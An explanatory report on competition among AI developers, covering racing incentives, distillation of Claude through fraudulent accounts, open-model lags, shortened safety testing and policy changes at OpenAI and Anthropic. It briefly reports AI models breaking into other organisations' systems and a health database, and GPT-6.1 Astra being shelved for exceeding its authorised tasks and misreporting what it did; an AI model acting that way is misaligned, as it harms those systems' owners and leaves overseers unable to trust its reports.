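The models also assume that developers weigh safety against performance in a consistent way. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes when this is reasonable. One case is a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares safety researchers' concerns but is under pressure, perhaps from a competitor a year behind. Another is a developer that cares less about the danger but will make some sacrifices to satisfy its worried staff.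 If the staff can choose the safety measures, they will pick the ones that do the most good for a given sacrifice.

The second case suggests that risk compensation could be weak. Suppose the developer will accept at most a 10 percent slowdown for safety. If its staff find a monitoring method that catches twice as many problems for the same slowdown, they can use it, and the developer has no extra speed to gain. A limit on total risk would have nearly the opposite effect, because a developer already at the limit could respond to every safety advance by building a more powerful system, until it reached the limit again.

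Redwood Research thinks that much of the pressure on developers to make AI safer will come from regulators, the public or employees who don't know the subject well. A developer will choose whatever measures satisfy those people most cheaply, and that choice may have little to do with how well the measures work. A cheap and effective safety method may then never get used if it is hard to explain or outsiders can't check it.

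## Do rivals lose or gain from a release or a price cut?

When a developer sells a stronger model, its rivals lose customers to it but also learn from it. The lost sales are a pecuniary externality. The knowledge is a real benefit that the rivals get for free, and it can reach them within months. The developer can keep a safety method secret, but it can't sell a stronger model without showing its rivals what is possible.

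### What o1 gave away

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long speculated that spending more computation on each answer would give models new abilities. OpenAI said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that the release itself showed the approach worked at scale, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

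A company can benefit when a rival's release shows that something works, even if it doesn't reveal how. Suppose a research project costs 100 and earns 250 if it succeeds. A company that gives it a 30 percent chance expects to earn 75, so it doesn't start. If a rival's product then leads the company to raise its estimate to 80 percent, it expects to earn 200 and goes ahead.

It is harder to say how much o1 sped up DeepSeek. The release list in DeepSeek (2026) dates an earlier version, R1-Lite, to 20 November 2024, little more than two months after o1, so DeepSeek had probably started similar work before o1 came out. R1 followed o1 by four months, but that gap doesn't measure how much later R1 would have come if OpenAI had not released o1.

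R1 also matched o1 less fully than it seemed to. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that R1, unlike the Chinese models of mid-2026, was not used by anyone for economically valuable work.

Some developers also give away their methods or models. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models. A leader can also learn from its followers. Arbel and Tokson cite reports that Meta then set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

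### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with a rival's model by asking it many variations of a question about one skill and training its own model to reproduce the answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese developers distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produced step-by-step training examples. It also had Claude grade answers for use as rewards in training. When Anthropic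 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic does not show how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. It also has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and it uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, which seems small given its reputation for copying, although a small number of well-chosen examples can still be valuable.

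Anthropic adds that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a company that wants Claude's coding skill doesn't need to copy its refusals, but Anthropic presents no tests of the claim.

A developer can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. Not releasing the model would prevent distillation almost completely, but then the developer would earn nothing from selling access.

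### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, as did the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) when it tested open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks.

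| Measured by | Followers | Skills tested | Published in 2026 | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General | May | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | May | About 8 months |
| AISI | Best open-weight models | Cybersecurity | July | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Cybersecurity | October | 6–7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models for tests they have seen. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report.

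In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware put the lag at three to six months. It reported that the lag could grow to nine months because the United States was restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American developers were blocking distillation.

The gap between the leading companies is much smaller than the gaps described above. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out within two months of each other in early 2026, and their scores on Epoch AI's capability index were less than a point apart. The average gap between open-weight and closed models on that index was eight points.

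### Is a short lead worth racing for?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson conclude that the case for racing is weak. They write mainly about a race between the United States and China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. They say that AI development has no point at which one side wins for good. The leader can't keep its knowledge to itself, so by speeding up it also speeds up its rivals. AI products also have few network effects, meaning that they don't become much more useful to each customer as others join, so an early lead in customers may not last. A developer that hurries therefore takes on all the downsides of hurrying for an advantage that lasts a few months.

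Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI knowledge spreads through papers, access to models and researchers who change jobs. But frontier AI also needs enormous investment and scarce chips. If chip controls widen the lag to nine months, that would suggest AI has more in common with chipmaking than they allow.

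A short lead can also be worth a lot of money. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion a year, or about $22 billion every four months. Even if only a tenth of that revenue depended on having the better model, a four-month lead would bring in about $2 billion.

An AI developer's lead could grow if each of its models helps to build the next. Arbel and Tokson argue that the lead would last only if growth were exponential. They doubt it would be, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and hardware and electricity would limit the pace. They expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves.

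A follower could stay four months behind, however, and still fall much further behind in capability. In Gan's takeoff scenario, capability rises from 0 to 1 over 18 months, and half of the rise comes in the last 3. Gan's formulas imply that a follower on the same path, four months later, trails by about 0.06 when the leader is four months in and by 0.59 when the leader finishes. Whether the leader gains anything permanent depends on what it can do with a system that capable before the follower has one too.

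A self-improving leader might also keep its models to itself. Rivals would then have no outputs to copy and might not even know that a method worked. Knowledge could still leak through theft or through staff who change jobs. Arbel and Tokson's argument is therefore stronger for today's market than for a takeoff. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers all say that their models already speed up their research, according to The Decoder, so the difference may soon matter. (For superintelligence, Arbel and Tokson have another answer, which is that deploying it before anyone can reliably align it would be reckless even for the winner.)

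### If every lab published everything

If fast copying weakens labs' motive to race, immediate copying should remove it. Gan analyzes this case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately and all labs share the same frontier.

No lab can then arrive before the others, so each of the three has a one-in-three chance of the prize however much research it does. Research by any one lab also shifts the arrival date and the risk for all three. Each lab's payoff is therefore a fixed share of the same total, and the same pace is best for all of them. They slow down as much as they would under a common rule, putting only 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research.

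Removing the prize alone would leave them at 0.33 percent, because each lab would still count only a third of the hazard it adds. When labs share the frontier, a lab's extra research moves the common arrival date by only a third as much, so its benefit also falls to a third.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of this:

- Publication takes time, and a lab keeps its head start until its findings are out. With Gan's contest sensitivity, a four-month head start over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to about 40 percent.
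- Labs can keep some research private, and they would then have a reason to speed up that part.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

The model also covers only the danger that developers lose control of AI. It leaves out misuse, where publication can do the most harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. GLM-5.3 produced attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

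Fast copying therefore shortens the time defenders have to prepare. Based on AISI's figures, if a closed model can find a new kind of flaw today, anyone will probably be able to download a comparable model in four to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass the safeguards on such models because no company controls access. Defenders can download the models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a breach. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

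### If the leader slows down

A short lag also supports an argument against slowing down. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took a strong Chinese model as evidence that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. Amodei supports pacing, but only up to the length of the American lead, because he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead after that. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes this limit and reports that nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

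Sacks disagrees with Arbel and Tokson about how much followers depend on the leader. Suppose a leader with a four-month lead pauses for six months. A follower that does all its own research catches up after four months and is two months ahead when the pause ends, while one that only copies the leader catches up just as fast but can't get ahead, because it has nothing left to copy.

Real followers both copy the leader and develop methods of their own. DeepSeek does more than copy, since its methods were good enough for Meta to study. If restrictions on distillation are now slowing Chinese developers, those developers depend on American models to some extent. But chip restrictions tightened at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

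### Would others have released it anyway?

Developers can defend a risky release by saying that somebody else would soon have released something similar. If so, the release adds only the harm done before that similar release would have come out. This is a fair argument, but that gap can be longer than it looks.

In an invented example, the leading developer releases a model that criminals misuse, causing 10 units of harm a month. Four months later, open-weight developers produce an equally capable model without effective safeguards, so the harm rises to 30 units a month. The first year's harm totals 4 × 10 + 8 × 30 = 280 units. The table compares this with what happens if the leader holds its model back.

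| If the leader doesn't release | Harm in the first year | Harm the release adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another company releases an equal model after 1 month, and the open-weight model comes after 5 | 250 | 30 |
| No other company is close, and the open-weight model still comes after 4 months | 240 | 40 |
| No other company is close, and the open-weight model takes 7 months without the leader's example and outputs | 150 | 130 |

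In the second row, the release makes the capability available four months early. In the last row it is seven months early, because the release also speeds up the open-weight model by three months, and the harm is greatest in those months. A developer can't tell which row it is in from the lag that Epoch AI measured, because followers had the leaders' models to study and copy and might have taken much longer without them.

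The argument also fails when several companies use it at once. If three developers have equally dangerous models ready on the same day, each can truthfully say that holding back alone would change nothing. But if all three held back, the public might get seven more months to prepare.

The same reasoning also reduces the benefits a company can claim. If it says its model brought the harm forward by only four months, it should also say that the model brought any new medicines forward by only four months.

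### Who gains from a price cut?

A price cut gives rivals much less to learn from than a release does, and most of its effects are transfers. DeepSeek's temporary price cut for V4-Pro is a good example. In May 2026, Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* reported that the company would make a 75 percent promotional discount permanent. The discount had lowered the top price from $3.48 to $0.87 per million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) On 16 August, DeepSeek raised the price of output to $1.98 at most hours and $3.96 at peak hours, which is higher than the price before the discount, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*.

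While DeepSeek's discount lasted, a business that used a billion output tokens a month paid $870 instead of $3,480. If it would have bought the same amount at full price, the $2,610 it saved each month was revenue that DeepSeek lost.

Rivals lose when they have to match a price cut. Suppose a rival sells 100 million tokens a month at $5 per million, and running the model costs it $2 per million. To keep its customers, it lowers its price to $3. If customers buy the same amount, they save $200 a month and the rival loses $200 in profit. If the lower price leads them to buy 50 million more tokens, they gain about $250 and the rival loses only $150, because it profits from the extra sales. The net gain is then about $100, because the extra tokens are worth more to customers than they cost to produce.

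Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Western press reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent and that Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise. The Financial Times linked the American companies' lower prices to competition from cheaper Chinese models. Falling costs probably contributed too.

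Whether DeepSeek's own price cut was economically efficient depends on the reason for it. Techzine's *DeepSeek puts downward pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google pricing* quotes an analyst who attributed the cut to a more efficient model. In August, however, DeepSeek said it was raising prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests that demand had exceeded what its chips could serve. If the discounted price was below the cost of serving customers, some of the extra use was worth less to them than it cost to provide.

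### Two ways a price cut could harm the public

Lower prices could leave developers with less money for safety work. There is good evidence that competition is reducing profits. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that a price war could keep China's AI industry unprofitable until 2030. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* says DeepSeek's low prices had raised doubts about the business models of OpenAI and Anthropic. But neither report has figures on safety budgets, so neither shows that a price cut led any developer to test less.

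In Gan's model, lower profits can make developers more or less reckless, depending on which profits fall. If price competition cut the prize for leadership to a third of its value and left each lab's ordinary business alone, the labs would slow down and the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If it instead cut the value of their ordinary business to a third and left the prize alone, the chance would rise to 81 percent. The labs would race as fast as the model allows because they would have less to lose and just as much to win. Both scenarios hold the safety share fixed, so they leave out any cut in the safety budget itself. A price war over today's models looks more like the second case if companies still expect one of them to dominate later.

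Lower AI prices could also make misuse cheaper. The Firefox result shows that an attack can already cost little. If the whole $1,000 was spent on tokens, a 75 percent price cut would reduce the cost to $250. The saving would hardly matter to a gang that expects to steal millions, but it could matter for mass fraud, where each attempt earns very little. The same cut would also make it cheaper for Mozilla to look for flaws.

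That is evidence that misuse is affordable, but not that DeepSeek's discount increased it. V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so a criminal can run it on rented chips and pay the rental price, whatever DeepSeek charges. DeepSeek could raise its own price in August but had no way to take back the copies people had already downloaded.

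## How have developers responded to their rivals' moves?

The models predict that a developer with a close rival will cut back on safety. Since 2025, companies have made several decisions that appear to fit this prediction, but they have also held back AI models and delayed training while their rivals carried on. Most of these decisions have more than one plausible explanation, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

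### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called this "reckless". City AM linked the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI in general, not to any one launch.

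OpenAI cited automation as its explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, credited automation for "a good balance". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still do slower "deep dives". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the same policy.

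The number of days OpenAI spent on testing doesn't show whether it cut back on safety work or made the same work less expensive. The public is no worse off if software now runs every test that experts used to run, but is less safe if OpenAI dropped the tests that need months of laboratory work.

GPT-4 is also hard to compare with later releases. It was a new generation of model, whereas some later releases were updates to models OpenAI had already tested, and an update may need less testing.

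Anthropic faced similar pressure two months earlier and added tests. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though rivals were hurrying out models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

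Anthropic looked careful for adding a week of tests, even though OpenAI looked reckless after testing for a week. The comparison would be more informative with figures for each model's total testing.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Within a week of the Financial Times story, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Under a new clause, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened and judge that lowering the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

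OpenAI wrote this clause without needing a rival to act first. It reasoned that a careless release by another developer could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards achieve.

That reasoning is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's AI, OpenAI prevents little by refusing the same help. Polborn's model fits this case because only the riskiest player matters in it. But a rival's uncontrollable AI doesn't make OpenAI's own AI easier to control. Each uncontrollable AI adds to the danger, as in Gan's model. The clause covers both kinds of danger, since AI self-improvement is among the capabilities that OpenAI tracks.

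The requirement to stay ahead of the careless rival limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's score 3. If the other conditions were met, OpenAI and any other developer with the same rule could drop to just above 3, but no lower. The rule prevents the repeated undercutting of a race to the bottom, but it also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

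OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause, so the public should find out if it happens. A rival's release could also affect a decision less visibly, because OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't announce that step separately, although it has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

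The same revision loosened the policy in a way that had no obvious connection with rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk because, OpenAI said, they didn't meet its definition of severe harm. Someone who knew only that OpenAI relaxed its policy during a race might blame the race for both changes.

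The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the policy because its models were approaching or crossing the policy's danger thresholds.

### The code red

The clearest response to a rival came in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten GPT-5 on important benchmarks and the Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI put off advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse, held daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after ChatGPT came out.

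Here the rival's move and OpenAI's response are both specific and came close together, but the reported response was ordinary competition. OpenAI delayed some products to improve ChatGPT, whose users probably benefited. The reported changes don't include shorter safety tests. A rush to improve a product could still leave less time for testing, especially if the transferred staff came from safety teams, but showing that would require separate evidence.

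*AI Roundup 147* also suggests that OpenAI had taken on too much by expanding into video, coding, advertising and shopping at once. If so, the company would have had to drop some projects eventually, and Gemini 3 mainly determined when it did so.

In the same week, Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model for harder problems, after delaying it for safety evaluations. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a company that has just gained ground can more easily delay a release, although Google may have run the same evaluations anyway.

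### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its safety policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment. The company now promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and presents the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

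The main reason Anthropic gave for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

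Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. Expectations alone can start a race, as in Choi and colleagues' model, but an explanation based on them is harder to check because there is no rival launch to compare with the date of the decision.

Rivals were only part of the official explanation. In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons:

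- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security against theft is "currently not possible".

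The last of these would be a problem even for a company with no rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes another such problem. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it.

Williams and Freund also point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the previous version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. In their account, the main change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards instead of strong ones, and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

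The starting point can matter a great deal in a coordination game. Suppose two developers both prefer that both of them test. They will keep testing if each tests until it sees the other skip, but they may both go on skipping if each waits to see the other test first, even though their preferences are the same in both cases. This applies only to stronger future safeguards, because Anthropic kept its existing ones.

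Williams and Freund still prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happens, Anthropic will have helped bring about the behavior it expected from its rivals.

### Models held back

Two months later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills it considered too dangerous for general release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, reports that Amodei later described holding the model back from February to June 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

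Months of lost sales are a much larger sacrifice than the extra week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a company with a lead of several months can wait without falling behind, so the decision doesn't show what Anthropic would do in a close race. A limited release also reduces the risk of lawsuits, attracts publicity and uses fewer chips. OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. It may have been following Anthropic's example, but any company whose model can break into computers has the same reason to be careful with it.

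OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Meta, as the headline suggests, was speeding up at the time. The most likely cause of OpenAI's slowdown was internal. In July one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company thought that a coming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

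On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at telling users truthfully what it had done. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

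OpenAI's decision not to launch fits poorly with the simplest account of a race, in which developers launch because they fear falling further behind. OpenAI was behind at the time. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, judged that Anthropic had a clear edge with its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI may have lost little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company hoped to reuse the shelved model's base for later versions. Customers also dislike an agent that does things they haven't authorised and then misreports them, so withholding the model was partly ordinary quality control. OpenAI was also under scrutiny. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) notes that one of the company's experimental models had recently got into an Australian health database.

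OpenAI's description of the decision changed. The day after the announcement, Altman described it on television as the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, presented it as an example of the company "pacing the development and release" of its models. Both descriptions may be true, but only the second implies that OpenAI gave something up.

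### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

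Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. In Gan's scenario, if a lab fell six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals, its chance of winning the prize would drop slightly, from 33 to about 31 percent.

Tech Trenches is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed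 something.

Much of the delayed work would have been worth doing even if Anthropic had no concern for the public. The company wanted to make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief could use them to cause harm, but a rival could also use them to compete with Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The company had also postponed some launches and the full internal use of an advanced model.

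Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't show that they valued the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

### Launches after the call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei published the first essay calling for pacing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, soon supported it. The launches continued nonetheless. The table takes its dates for Anthropic from Tech Trenches, for OpenAI from Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), and for Google from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

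| Date in 2026 | Launches | Restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest run |
| Early September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | |
| 12 September | | Amodei calls for pacing, and other leaders soon support it |
| 21–27 September | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
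| Mid-October to 18 November | Google: four Gemini 4 models | |
| 26 October | | Anthropic discloses that it has delayed its next training run |
| 9 November | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | |
| 30 November | | Anthropic announces that the delay will last at least six weeks |

The totals for all of September were much higher. NDTV reports that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 models from ten Chinese companies. By NDTV's own count, the main American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12. Both counts include the days before Amodei's essay, and the American one includes minor variants.

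Launches in the weeks after 12 September mostly reflect decisions made earlier in the year, so they are weak evidence that the leaders didn't mean what they said. A model takes months to train and test, and Anthropic had almost certainly finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before that date. The training runs that companies started, postponed or cancelled after the essay would be better evidence, but outsiders know about those only when a company chooses to mention them.

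The leaders had also endorsed slowing down together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan based on outside evaluators, common standards and government help. A developer that endorses a slowdown but still launches on schedule may sincerely want everyone to slow down and be waiting for reason to believe that its rivals will, or it may only want good publicity before selling shares.

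### Why the record can't settle the cause

When two developers speed up together, one may be reacting to the other, or both may be reacting to something else. Developers buy similar chips, read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and need money from investors. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic needed steadily better models to justify their valuations. A developer that had borrowed heavily to buy chips would want revenue quickly even if it had no close competitor.

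Investor pressure and rival pressure also overlap. Investors compare companies, so a rival's launch may prompt a shareholder to ask a developer a difficult question. Counting that as pressure from investors alone would be misleading.

Developers can also become more cautious because of a shared cause rather than in response to each other. A timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* shows that between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents gave all four companies a reason to be more careful that autumn, whether or not they noticed a rival slowing down.

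The companies' explanations don't resolve this, because a developer can say "a rival would do it" to present a profitable decision as a forced one, and outsiders can't easily disprove it. The claim can also be overstated. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Before the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some of their work without any new law requiring it. These delays lasted weeks, so a long pause may still be as difficult as the two heads suggested.

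Companies can also exaggerate their sacrifices. Amodei has written that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to do what it thought was right. Zvi agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this sometimes happens, but adds that Anthropic is sometimes forced into such decisions by pressures that aren't obvious from outside.

Some cases are also more likely to become known than others. A newspaper will report that a company has cut its testing from months to days, but probably not that one kept its tests the same after a rival's launch. Companies publicise the models they hold back and seldom mention those they considered holding back but released. Counting the known cases therefore can't show how often developers give in to pressure.

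### What would separate rivals from other causes

The most useful records would be dated testing plans. If a developer had planned eight weeks of tests and cut them to four the week after a rival's launch, the launch would be a plausible cause. If it had decided on the shorter schedule a month before the launch, the launch probably wasn't the cause, unless the developer had expected it. The plans would also need to list the tests, so an outsider could tell whether the developer had dropped some or found a faster way to run them.

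Comparing a developer's products could rule out some causes that affect them all. Suppose a rival launches a strong coding model, and a developer cuts the tests on its own coding model from eight weeks to four. Over the same period, it cuts the tests on a drug discovery model, which has no new competition, from eight weeks to five. Better testing software or impatient investors could explain the three weeks cut from both models' tests. The rival's launch might explain the additional week cut from the coding model's tests, provided nothing else affected that model in particular.

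Accidents that delay a rival's launch would make it even easier to tell whether a developer is responding to that rival. If a fire at a data centre caused the delay, only the threat from the rival would weaken, while the danger of AI and the demands of investors would stay roughly the same. A developer that then restored tests it had planned to skip would almost certainly have been responding to the rival.

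OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra offers a rough way to check whether fear of rivals shortens testing. From 28 September, other developers had one less October launch to worry about. If that fear does shorten testing, Google and Anthropic should have tested their next models for longer than they had planned. Their schedules for Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 could show whether they did. However, the incidents that made OpenAI cautious could also have made its rivals cautious, which would lengthen testing for a different reason.

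Outside evaluators working inside the companies could collect these records, if their access covered plans and meetings as well as models. When managers changed a schedule, the evaluators could record the reason immediately, before anyone had to defend the decision in public. They could also compare several companies without publishing any company's launch dates in advance.

Even complete records could not show how much testing a developer would do without rivals, because every frontier developer has some. The records could still show how testing changes when competition becomes stronger or weaker.

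## Do people take more risk when a rival does?

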